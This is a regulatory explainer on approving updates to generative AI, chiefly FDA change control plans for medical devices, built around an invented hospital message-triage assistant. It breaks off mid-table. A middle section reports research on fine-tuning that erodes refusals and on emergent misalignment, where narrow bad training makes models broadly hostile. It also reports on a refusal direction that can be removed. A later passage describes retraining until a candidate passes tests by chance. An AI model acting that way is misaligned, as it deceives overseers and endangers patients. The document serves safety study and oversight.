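# Regulating behaviour-changing updates to generative AI after approval

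## What regulators approve, and how an update changes it

In many fields, including medicines and medical devices, a company may not sell a product until a regulator, or a body acting for one, has checked it. The check covers the product as it was at that time, but software makers keep changing what they sell. Generative AI models, which produce new text, images or sound resembling the data they learned from, are very easy to change. The best known are large language models, the kind behind chatbots. A company can alter how such a product answers by training the model further, or just by rewriting a paragraph of instructions, and the screen may look exactly the same to the user.

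An *update* here means any change after approval that can alter the outputs. Usually someone at the company decides whether users may have it, but sometimes an official does. Most of the examples below come from health care, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has been asking publicly how to handle such changes. The agency is acting early. The trade news outlet MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device then on sale used generative AI in a regulated way.

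### The parts of a generative product

Makers of generative products often build on a *base model*, or foundation model, that another developer trained on a very large and general body of data. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, notes that these developers typically cannot know everything their data contain, and that the firms adapting a base model to a particular use are usually not the ones that built it.

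*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at a large Dutch academic hospital that shows how a product is built around a base model. When a patient writes in through the hospital's portal, one language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorts the message into one of four categories (general, results, medications, paperwork). Each category has its own *prompt*, a set of written instructions, which the software combines with the patient's message and selected facts from the chart, such as allergies and current medicines. A second model, GPT-4, then drafts a reply. The clinician can start from the draft or from a blank page, but cannot send the draft without reviewing it.

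This tool's particular behaviour comes from its prompts, since nobody trained a model for it. The team rewrote the prompts in three to six rounds, testing each round on at least 20 old messages per category. Six physicians then tried the result in a dummy environment for three months. After that, the team kept the prompts unchanged for the length of the study.

Another maker might have used *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes how to do this with a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The customer uploads a file of sample prompts, each with the desired answer. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its output, and the customer gets back a model with a new identifier. Ten examples, the minimum, are enough to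 make a different model, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100.

Many products also look up documents, such as treatment guidelines, and give the model the relevant passages along with the question. Most have filters that block certain inputs or outputs. There are also settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. The Dutch team set it to zero to make results easier to reproduce.

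All of these can change after approval. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) counts 48 ways of adapting an existing model. It separates those that alter the weights from those, like prompting and document retrieval, that alter only the model's input. It excludes filters because they do not change the model, but adds that they may still matter to regulators. It also rightly criticises the loose use of "fine-tuning", which can mean retraining every weight, retraining some of them, or training a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. Here the term covers all three.

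Fine-tuning a hosted model produces a new model identifier, but editing a prompt or revising a guideline in the document library does not, so someone who tracks only model versions will miss both of those changes.

No single party controls all the parts, either. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's latest thinking, distinguishes between changes initiated by the device maker and changes made by the base model's developer. The hospital may also make changes if it maintains the document library. For bought-in software generally, the FDA's position is that the device maker gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device.

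### What the approval covers

A regulator approves only a particular version of a product for a stated purpose, based on evidence that the version serves that purpose acceptably.

The *intended purpose* (the FDA says "intended use") is what the people legally responsible for the product mean it to do. Labels, advertisements and spoken claims can be evidence of that intent, so the purpose depends on what the maker says as well as on how the software works. The Dutch hospital concluded that its drafting tool fell outside the European medical device rules because it exists to reduce paperwork and gives no clinical decision support. That argument would be much harder to make for a tool that told staff which patient to call first.

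Generative models do not always stay within a fixed purpose. The FDA gives the example of a product meant to summarise a consultation. If the model invents content, the summary may contain a diagnosis that nobody raised during the consultation. The product has then done something outside its purpose, although its label has not changed. An update can make such errors more or less frequent.

A *version* is the exact combination of parts that the maker tested. Regulators have preferred versions that do not change. The usual term is a "locked" model, which the FDA's briefing defines as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. As of November 2024, the agency had authorised no unlocked AI devices. A generative model can meet the second condition of this definition but not the first, because its answers to the same input may vary even if its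 weights never change. This matters for testing because a difference between two versions may be due to chance.

*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) uses "adaptive" for models whose makers retrain them in distinct steps, each of which produces a new version. These models fall between locked models and those that learn continuously from every case.

 

That gives a reviewer something definite to test. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* also describes a related difficulty, the trade-off between a model's capacity to learn new things and to keep what it knew.

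The test results in the file of evidence describe the version that the maker tested, and after an update some of them may no longer hold. Testers of ordinary software can often settle this by checking the part that changed. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works poorly for AI agents, systems that plan and act over several steps, because failures often come from the way the parts work together. It also points out that classical testing treats correctness as settled before release. Of the 262 papers it surveyed, 105 dealt mainly with how agents behave and only 14 with whether behaviour stays acceptable over time. A message tool is simpler than most agents, but it also combines a model with a prompt and a patient's chart, and a change to one can disrupt how they work together.

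### An invented case: the hospital message assistant

Later sections return to the following hypothetical example. A company sells hospitals an assistant that sorts patients' messages into urgent, same-day and routine, and drafts a reply to each. It runs on a hosted language model, and a regulator has approved it for this purpose. Clinicians check every draft before it is sent, but the label determines how soon they see the message, so a wrong label can cause harm before a clinician checks the draft.

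The company now wants to fine-tune the model on 20,000 recent messages, each paired with the final urgency staff gave it and the reply a clinician sent. The approved version in use is the *incumbent*, and the fine-tuned version is the *candidate*.

The example is plausible. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) draws on 246,588 message threads from Stanford Health Care over three months, each with the patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's final reply. At that rate, 20,000 messages is about a week's traffic. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a hosted model, to classify outpatient messages from an Illinois health system. The company would also have a motive, because in the Dutch study clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of replies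 and kept more than a tenth of its wording in fewer than half of those. The example does assume a supplier that still offers fine-tuning. OpenAI has closed the service to new customers and will stop existing ones from starting new training runs on January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* list.

Sorting messages by urgency is also hard, so a candidate could do it better or worse. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and found a clinical hazard in 8.2% of them. The single tool with the best balance caught 59% of the hazards and correctly passed 59% of the harmless messages. One workflow caught 94% of the hazards, but it sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician. The language models in the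 trial (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) have newer successors, so the exact figures will become outdated. Dangerous messages will still be rare, because their rarity depends on the patients and not on the model.

Because urgent messages are rare, average accuracy can mislead. Suppose the company tests both versions on 1,000 messages, of which 82 are urgent. The current version labels 850 correctly, including 70 of the urgent ones. The updated version labels 880 correctly, but only 50 of the urgent ones, perhaps because most of its 20,000 training messages were routine. The update raises overall accuracy by three percentage points but puts 20 more urgent patients in the wrong queue.

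| Out of 1,000 messages (invented figures) | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all messages | 850 | 880 |
| Correct labels, the 82 urgent messages | 70 | 50 |
| Correct labels, the 918 other messages | 780 | 830 |

The worse handling of urgent messages is a *regression*, meaning that the candidate does worse at something the incumbent did acceptably. A *negative flip* is a single message that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong. There are at least 20 negative flips here, and possibly many more, because gains on other messages offset flips in the totals.

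### Four ways to treat the update

A regulator could **freeze the product** by refusing the candidate update and holding the company to the approved version. The evidence file would then still describe the product that patients use, but the company could not improve it, even to repair known faults. The frozen model could also get worse under either of two changes that Afdideh and colleagues distinguish. The inputs can shift, as when a hospital takes on a new group of patients who describe symptoms in different words, or the right answer can shift, as when a new guideline makes a once routine symptom urgent.

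A maker may not be able to freeze a hosted model for long. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless it has safety or legal reasons to move faster. It has scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to shut down on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. When a base model is shut down, so are its fine-tuned versions. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by arranging dedicated capacity, but a maker cannot count on that when it applies for approval.

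**Reviewing each change** is cautious but slow. The company submits the updated version with new evidence and waits for a decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) describes how makers of AI devices, which may need repeated adjustment, may have to apply separately each time. While an application is pending, the approved version keeps making any mistakes the update would have fixed. A long wait also gives the company a reason to submit several changes together, which makes it harder to tell what effect each one had. Even a careful review can detect only the problems it tests for.

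**Regulators can authorise planned changes in advance.** When a company first seeks approval, it describes the updates it expects to make and the tests each must pass. The leading example is the FDA's predetermined change control plan. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the company can later release the listed updates without a new submission if it follows the plan, but needs one for any change that is not in the plan or cannot meet its criteria. Similarly, the EU AI Act counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it at the start. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats predetermined change control plans as central to regulating AI that keeps changing, because approval was designed for products that don't change.

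Before its first sale, the hospital assistant's maker would have had to foresee that it would fine-tune on recent messages, and choose the tests for that update. This is risky because the regulator accepts the tests before anyone has seen the candidate. If they measure only overall accuracy, the candidate in the table passes, and the maker already has permission to release it.

**Allowing changes and monitoring them** lets the company release a candidate update on its own judgement and then track the results. Improvements arrive fastest this way, and the company spends less on applications and more on monitoring. The risk is that a regression affects patients before anyone detects it, and rare, serious errors may take a long time to detect.

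According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty when it authorises a device in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The methods the agency mentions include repeating the original tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the output. The question comes from *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that the agency says is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

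A regulator can also combine the four. The same paper's options for handling changes range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before release. It seems sensible to match the treatment to the update, perhaps with a record for a corrected spelling in the prompt and a full review for a new base model. The fine-tuning run on 20,000 messages falls somewhere between, depending on what it changed in the model besides what the company intended.

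## Recording what an update changes, including its side effects

Before a reviewer can find out what a fine-tuning run changed, the company has to describe what it did. Afdideh and colleagues give an example of how little a typical log entry may contain: a version number and one sentence stating that the company fine-tuned a medical model on recent hospital data to improve performance and add new clinical guidelines. Nobody can tell from this which kind of fine-tuning the company used or whether the change is permanent. The guidelines may have gone into the training data, for the model to learn, or into a document library, where a reviewer can read them. An auditor with only this entry cannot judge whether the whole product needs testing again.

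Their rewritten entry splits the update into two changes, a small add-on to the model and a revised document library, and describes each under six headings. The hospital assistant's fine-tuning run might look like this under the same headings, with invented details.

| Heading | Entry for the hospital message assistant |
|---|---|
| Mechanism: what changes | Model weights, through training on example answers. Prompts, filters and settings stay the same. |
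| Goal: why | To match the urgency staff finally chose more often, and to draft replies closer to those clinicians send. |
| Data: what it needs | 20,000 messages from one week in March, each with its final urgency and the reply sent. 1,100 are urgent. |
| Persistence: how long it lasts | Permanent, until another version replaces it. One unscheduled run. |
| Scope: how much of the model | Unknown. The supplier does not disclose whether it trains all the weights or an add-on. |
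| Model type | Large language model, hosted by the supplier, with its exact identifier. |

If the company rewrote the prompt in the same release, the prompt would need its own entry. The "unknown" is realistic, though it may look odd in a regulatory file. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the hosted model GPT-4o-mini, but they could see and control so little of the process that they could not compare the results directly with those for models they trained themselves.

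An entry of this kind records what the company meant to change. A candidate that puts an additional 20 urgent patients in the wrong queue could have the same entry as one that adds none. Afdideh and colleagues accept this and say their scheme cannot replace testing the whole product.

### What each method alters, and how to undo it

A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can adjust every number. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a matrix *W* as it was and trains two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*. The software then uses

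*W′ = W + sBA*

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. With *B* and *A* only 16 numbers wide (a "rank" of 16), training adjusts about 131,000. The trained pair is called an adapter.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, each marked with the one people preferred, and adjusts the weights so that the model favours answers like the preferred ones. Developers use it to set a model's tone and to teach it which requests to refuse. It can adjust all the weights or only an adapter.

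| Method | What it alters | What can change in use | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Anything the model does | Restore a saved copy of the whole model |
| LoRA | A small add-on; the original weights stay fixed | Anything the model does while the adapter is on | Remove the adapter, unless someone has merged it into the weights |
| Preference training | All weights or an adapter | Mainly tone, helpfulness and refusals, with possible effects elsewhere | As for whichever weights it altered |
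| Prompt change | Instructions the model reads with each message | Format, style, procedure, emphasis | Restore the old text |
| Retrieval change | Documents, or how the software searches them | Facts and guidance available for an answer | Restore the old documents, index and search settings |

Undoing an update restores the earlier software but does not take back replies that patients have already received. If the model is hosted, the update can be undone only if the supplier still runs the old version.

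### Why a narrow fine-tune changes other behaviour

A language model uses the same weights to label the urgency of patients' messages, draft replies and refuse dangerous requests, so training it for one of these tasks can disrupt another.

Refusals are the best-studied case. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers locate refusal inside a model. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record the numbers passing between its layers, and subtract one group's average from the other's. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. Removing it suppresses refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Training on medical or legal text can weaken refusals even when the text has nothing to do with refusing.

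*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether random changes to a model's weights, as large as those from a real fine-tuning run, would also raise the rate of unsafe answers. The real run raised the measured rate in Korean by 14.1 points, while two random changes moved it by 0.3 points up and 0.3 down, which is indistinguishable from no change. In another experiment, training on news summaries made the model better at summarising, but the unsafe rate still rose by 4.5 points. These tests were exploratory, but they are evidence against assuming that an update which improves a model at its intended task has done no damage elsewhere.

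Another explanation, from *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), is that safety is lost through "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, write its own answers to the training questions and then fine-tuning it on those answers. Harmful behaviour rose far less than after training on harmless answers written by people, and in one case it fell at first. The loss of safety therefore seems to come more from content or formatting that is new to the model than from training itself. The hospital's 20,000 clinician replies would be new in that sense.

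Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less safe. As Fraser and colleagues recount, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers chosen for being innocuous, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Fraser and colleagues repeated the experiment on two newer models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, saving 150 versions during training and testing them with 440 unsafe requests from a standard test. Compliance rose substantially for both models and both datasets. Very little training may be enough to cause this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples severely degraded safety, and adds that filters for toxic training data don't help because the examples contain nothing toxic.

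### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had fine-tuned to write code with security holes began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour much more widely.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in Betley and colleagues' results, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, against 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was, because nobody picked those 48 questions for their results. In a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, and the wider effect largely disappeared. The code itself was therefore not the cause, and the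 effect seems to depend on the kind of character that would write such code without warning anyone.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* proposes such a mechanism. It reports a pattern of internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that several unrelated kinds of bad training data share. Blocking the pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without that training produced them at rates up to 45.4%. This is good evidence that the pattern contributes to misalignment, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), published four months later, still describes the cause as contested.

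Even small changes to the weights can produce the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports it across model families and sizes, even with a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. Training on data other than computer code can also cause it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies from one test question to another, so a test with only a handful of questions could easily miss it.

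No hospital supplier would deliberately train on bad replies, and these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of a few careless replies among thousands of good ones. It would still be sensible for clinicians to check a sample of the 20,000 replies for dismissive or dangerous advice before training. This check would not prevent training on good replies from weakening the model's refusals.

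### Side effects in medicine, law and finance

*SafeTune* (2026) is the largest comparison by subject. It fine-tuned four small open models on harmless data from up to five fields, producing 16 versions in all. The share of harmful requests refused fell in 15 of them. It fell by 15.7 and 23.8 percentage points in the two medical versions, by 28.4 and 35.9 in the two legal ones, and by at most 5.6 in those trained on mathematics. Training on code reduced it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another, so the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of the drop on its own. Each figure comes from a single training run.

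Its closest parallel to the hospital assistant is a clinical model trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's score on a medical exam held steady, but its refusal rate on one standard test dropped from 87.0% to 57.5%, which a reviewer who saw only the exam score would have missed.

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found much smaller effects. The study covered 216 runs with three even smaller models, trained on healthcare, legal or financial data. Ordinary fine-tuning made the safety-trained models comply with harmful requests only 3.3 percentage points more often on average, and the largest rise was 10.3 points, for one model trained on healthcare data. On a test of truthfulness, that model lost about six points after healthcare or financial training, while another gained two after legal or financial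 training. One possible reason for the smaller effects, though this is a guess, is that much of the healthcare data was exam questions with short answers, and open-ended conversation may do more damage. The two studies also differ in their models and scoring.

Medical training does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the medical model UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general-purpose counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Medical training can also affect more than refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version, which did worse on all six safety measures, including keeping its priorities stable and treating demographic groups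 alike. These two measures probably matter more than refusals for the hospital assistant, because a clinician would notice dangerous instructions in a draft but might never notice that messages from one group of patients had begun to wait longer.

General safety tests can miss such problems. *SafeTune* also trained a lending assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. After training, the assistant made better decisions, and its refusal rate on a general safety test fell by only four points. But on prompts about fair lending, it justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion in 96% of answers, up from an already bad 67%. The paper also reports a "collapse" in refusals of those prompts, from 8.3% to zero. These percentages fit a test of just 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell from two to none. The rise in biased justifications, which would be from 16 answers to 23, is more convincing.

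Scoring can go wrong. Paramkusham's program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". It looked for straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals with curly ones. This inflated one model's apparent failures several-fold and made its safety seem to have collapsed when it had not. *SafeTune* reports one medical model that scored 79.5% for refusals on one test and 22.1% on another. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to safety prompts with incoherent text, which automatic judges score unreliably. A company should therefore keep the answers as well as the scores, so that somebody can score the answers again.

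### Repeated runs of one recipe

Repeating a training run may produce a different model, even if the first run was perfectly documented. A number called the *seed* controls the random parts of training, mainly the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues saw, versions of Llama-3.2-1B that differed only in their seed complied with between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests.

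Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*. They define a *recipe* as everything that determines the result except chance: the base model, the data, the training procedure and the software. A *checkpoint* is the saved model from one run. They ran 36 recipes for detecting invented answers 59 times each. They counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on invented answers) fell below 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

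One recipe averaged 88.4%, but almost none of its runs scored near that average. Most scored about 97%, while 12 of the 59 failed, several with scores close to random guessing. Of the 27 recipes whose average met the 70% threshold, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

A single good result is weak evidence about the recipe, and the arithmetic is short. If a recipe fails with probability *p*, the chance that *N* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 0.1 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with *N* passes at 90% confidence:

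*p = 1 − 0.1^(1/N)*

The limit is 90% after one pass and 37% after five. It takes 22 passes to bring it below 10%, and after 59 it is 3.8%.

New data can also make a reliable training recipe fail. Choi and colleagues found that a recipe that never failed in 59 runs on question-and-answer data failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue. New messages from the same hospitals would be a smaller change, but the company could not assume that last quarter's record still held.

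Most of these recipes produced classifiers, and sorting messages by urgency is also a form of classification. Many of the classifiers were built on small, older models that are known to collapse in training, but a recipe that trained the larger Qwen3-14B to write out its answers averaged 75% and also failed in 7 of 59 runs. These results do not undermine a test of the exact model that the company will release, because that test concerns only those weights. They matter when a regulator approves future runs in advance based on a past one, or when a company trains several candidates and reports only the best. Choi and colleagues looked at the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned models and found that three reported more than one run and none gave a failure rate.

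### What the change record should contain

For a corrected spelling in a prompt, most of the following would take a few words. For the hospital assistant's fine-tuning run, a reviewer would want all of it:

- The identifiers of the incumbent and the candidate, and the version of every part each one uses: base model, prompts, documents, filters and settings. This includes any replacement of the base model by its supplier.
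- A separate six-part entry for each thing the company changed, with unknowns marked as unknown.
- The behaviour the company expects to change and the behaviour it expects to stay the same, with a later note of any measured leakage outside that declared scope.
- The source and dates of the training data, what the company removed, who supplied the labels, and how many examples are urgent or come from each patient group.
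- The training settings and every run the company made, including discarded ones, with all the scores and the reason for choosing this candidate.
- Results for both versions on the intended task and on things nobody meant to alter, such as refusals, urgent messages and differences between patient groups. The individual answers and the scoring method belong here too.
- Each known side effect, and the name of the person who accepted it.
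- The steps for restoring the incumbent, how long they take, and the date until which the supplier will keep that version running.

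## Writing a change control plan for the FDA

Once the company has recorded what it changed, it must work out whether US law lets it release the update without going back to the FDA. That depends partly on how the product first reached the market. Most moderate-risk devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, the *predicate*, and the FDA then "clears" it. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

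### When a change needs a new submission

Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the maker of a cleared device must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The rule for approved devices, 21 CFR 814.39, is broader. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that the maker needs a supplement to its approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, significantly or not, unless an exception applies.

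A 2017 FDA guidance on software changes turns the rule for cleared devices into a series of questions. A change usually needs no submission if its only purpose is to strengthen cybersecurity or to return the software to the specification that the FDA last cleared. It does need one if it creates a new way for the device to cause serious harm, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect, whether for better or worse, performance that matters to the intended use.

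The maker answers these questions itself. If it decides no submission is necessary, it documents the change in its quality records, and the maker of an approved device also mentions the change in a periodic report to the FDA.

Suppose the hospital message assistant reached the market through a 510(k). If the company corrected a spelling in the prompt, it would probably only need to record the change in its own files. But the fine-tuning run is meant to change which messages the assistant labels urgent, so under the default rule the company would need a new clearance for this run and another for next quarter's.

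### Section 515C and the guidance

Congress created an alternative in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device statute. A change does not need a new 510(k) or PMA supplement if it is consistent with a change control plan that the FDA has already cleared or approved. The FDA had suggested the idea in 2019 for devices that use machine learning, but the statute covers all types of devices, as FDA staff pointed out in a webinar.

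The statute also requires changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use, and a cleared device to remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require particular labelling, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. A competitor using the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, other companies' products could be judged against a version that only its maker had assessed. Once the FDA clears the updated version in a later submission, that version can serve as a predicate too.

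The FDA published draft guidance on change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, which is not binding, in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), writing on an FDA law blog, found few changes from the draft. The most noticeable was that the title now covers AI in general, not just machine learning.

The FDA reissued its guidance on August 18, 2025, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to a newsletter from The FDA Group, a consultancy, the reissue removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. In the December text, the FDA had described the guidance as consistent with the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and had taken its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order. The law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of the August text includes the same three-part plan,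 the same limits and six worked examples, so a company that had drafted a plan in the spring of 2025 probably had little to rewrite.

### The three parts of a plan

A plan is a separate document inside the submission, with its own title and version number, and the FDA reviews it together with the device.

The plan begins with a *description of modifications*, which lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a small number of changes, each specific enough to test. For each change, the maker states the performance it expects, how often it will make the change, and whether the change will be automatic or need a person's approval. The maker also says whether every customer will get the same version. Versions may differ between customers. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains ventilator software to suit patients with a particular condition at different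 sites. The agency will consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex and suggests limiting how far they can go.

The *modification protocol* then describes how the maker will build, test and release each change. One of its stated goals is for the maker to generate the same information it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, and keep it on file. A plan therefore does not reduce the evidence behind an update, but nobody at the agency has to look at the results before release. The protocol has four elements.

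*Data management* covers where the maker will get new examples and how it will keep the test data away from the people who train the model. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The maker also has to explain how it will establish the right answer for each case, which the FDA calls the reference standard. If clinicians supply it, the FDA wants to know how many there are, what qualifications they have, and how they settle disagreements. It also asks what the maker will do if it reuses a test set, because developers gradually learn what passes.

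*Retraining* covers which parts of the model may change, what will trigger a new round (such as a certain amount of new data or signs that performance is drifting), and how the maker will keep the model from learning its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

*Performance evaluation* covers the measurements, the statistical methods and the *acceptance criteria*, which are the results a candidate must reach, set before testing. The FDA wants the maker to test the specifications it did not intend to change as well as those it did. It also wants each candidate compared with both the original device and the latest version. Both comparisons are necessary, because if four updates in a row each missed another 4% of urgent messages, each might look tolerable beside the one before, but the last would miss 16 percentage points more than the product the FDA reviewed.

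*Update procedures* cover how the maker delivers the new version to users, what it tells them, how it monitors performance afterwards and when it goes back to the old version.

The last part of the plan is the *impact assessment*, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually, compared with the unmodified device, and then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Assessing changes together suits generative products, because parts that each pass alone can still work badly together. The FDA also suggests a table matching every planned change to the methods that support it, so that a reviewer can spot any change that has no test.

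### Changes that do not belong in a plan

By statute, a change control plan cannot include a change to the device's intended use. The FDA is nearly as strict about changes to the *indications for use*, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, because it finds most such changes difficult to judge in advance. It allows a few exceptions, such as naming an additional device that the product works with. Whether a plan can include any other change depends on the change and the risk of the device, and the agency says that some changes may be unsuitable for any device.

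The FDA's hypothetical examples are more helpful than its general rule. A company whose software reads photographs of skin lesions can plan to support more smartphones, as long as their cameras meet a minimum specification. It cannot use the same plan to add a heat-sensing camera or to sell a version that patients use on their own. A company whose software spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays can plan to support more X-ray machines. If it also trains the software to find collapsed lungs, it needs a new submission, even though the new function is as accurate as the old one.

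The example closest to the difficulties of generative AI is an alarm for intensive care. The company retrains the model under its plan and then notices that the new version, unlike the old one, can predict when a patient will become unstable. The company needs a new submission before it can advertise this unplanned ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The example does not cover retraining that adds a behaviour the company neither wants nor notices.

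### Failed tests and departures from the plan

If a candidate misses an acceptance criterion, the maker should record the failure and not release that change. However, the maker may test again if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted test file.

A company fine-tuning a language model could easily abuse this exception, perhaps unintentionally. Choi and colleagues found that training runs using the same recipe can differ a good deal by chance, so a company that keeps retraining will eventually get a version that passes. That version may be better, or it may have passed this test by chance. The FDA asks about repeated use of test data but sets no limit on attempts. It would be wise for the plan to set a limit and for the company to report the number of attempts with the result.

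Releasing a version that failed its tests, or testing it by a method other than the one in the plan, is a deviation. A significant change made this way probably needs a new submission. A deviation generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", so it is illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. In the ventilator example, the company still needs a new submission even though it retrains its model for a purpose listed in the plan, because it had to determine the right answers by a different method from the one it had described.

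A company may always leave a planned change unmade, or file an ordinary submission for it instead.

### What users learn, and how the plan itself changes

The maker should tell users in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or how they use it. The FDA recommends that after an update the maker add what changed, how well the device now performs, what data the maker used, and how users will hear about changes. The labelling should not describe an update that the user's version lacks. The public summary of the device should also outline the planned changes, the tests and the results a change must achieve, though the maker can withhold trade secrets.

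Two of the guidance's many further questions for makers would matter to a hospital: whether users can decline an update, and whether the maker will run earlier patients' data through the new version and report any clinically significant differences in the results. Rerunning the data would help little with a message sorted last month, since staff have already read it, but would help more with a device that reads scans.

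The maker will generally need another submission to amend a plan. The FDA suggests sending a copy with the changes marked, and says it will focus on the biggest differences. It does not intend to re-examine updates already released under the plan. Baumhardt notes that a Special 510(k), a quicker route for companies modifying their own devices, can be used to amend a plan but not to establish one.

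A company whose device is already on sale can add a change control plan by making a new submission to the FDA. Glytec did this for Glucommander, a tool for managing patients' blood sugar. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the device, Glytec filed to update cybersecurity controls and add a change control plan. If the FDA and a maker cannot agree on a plan, the agency may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

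### A short plan for the hospital message assistant

The intensive care alarm is a good model for the assistant's plan. The alarm's maker wants fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies, just as the message company wants more correct labels without missing more urgent messages. The alarm's maker therefore promises to reduce false alarms significantly while keeping sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software catches, within a *non-inferiority margin*. This margin is the largest loss of performance, fixed in advance, that a candidate may show and still pass. All the details of the assistant's plan are invented, and a real plan would be much longer.

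| Part of the plan | Draft for the hospital message assistant |
|---|---|
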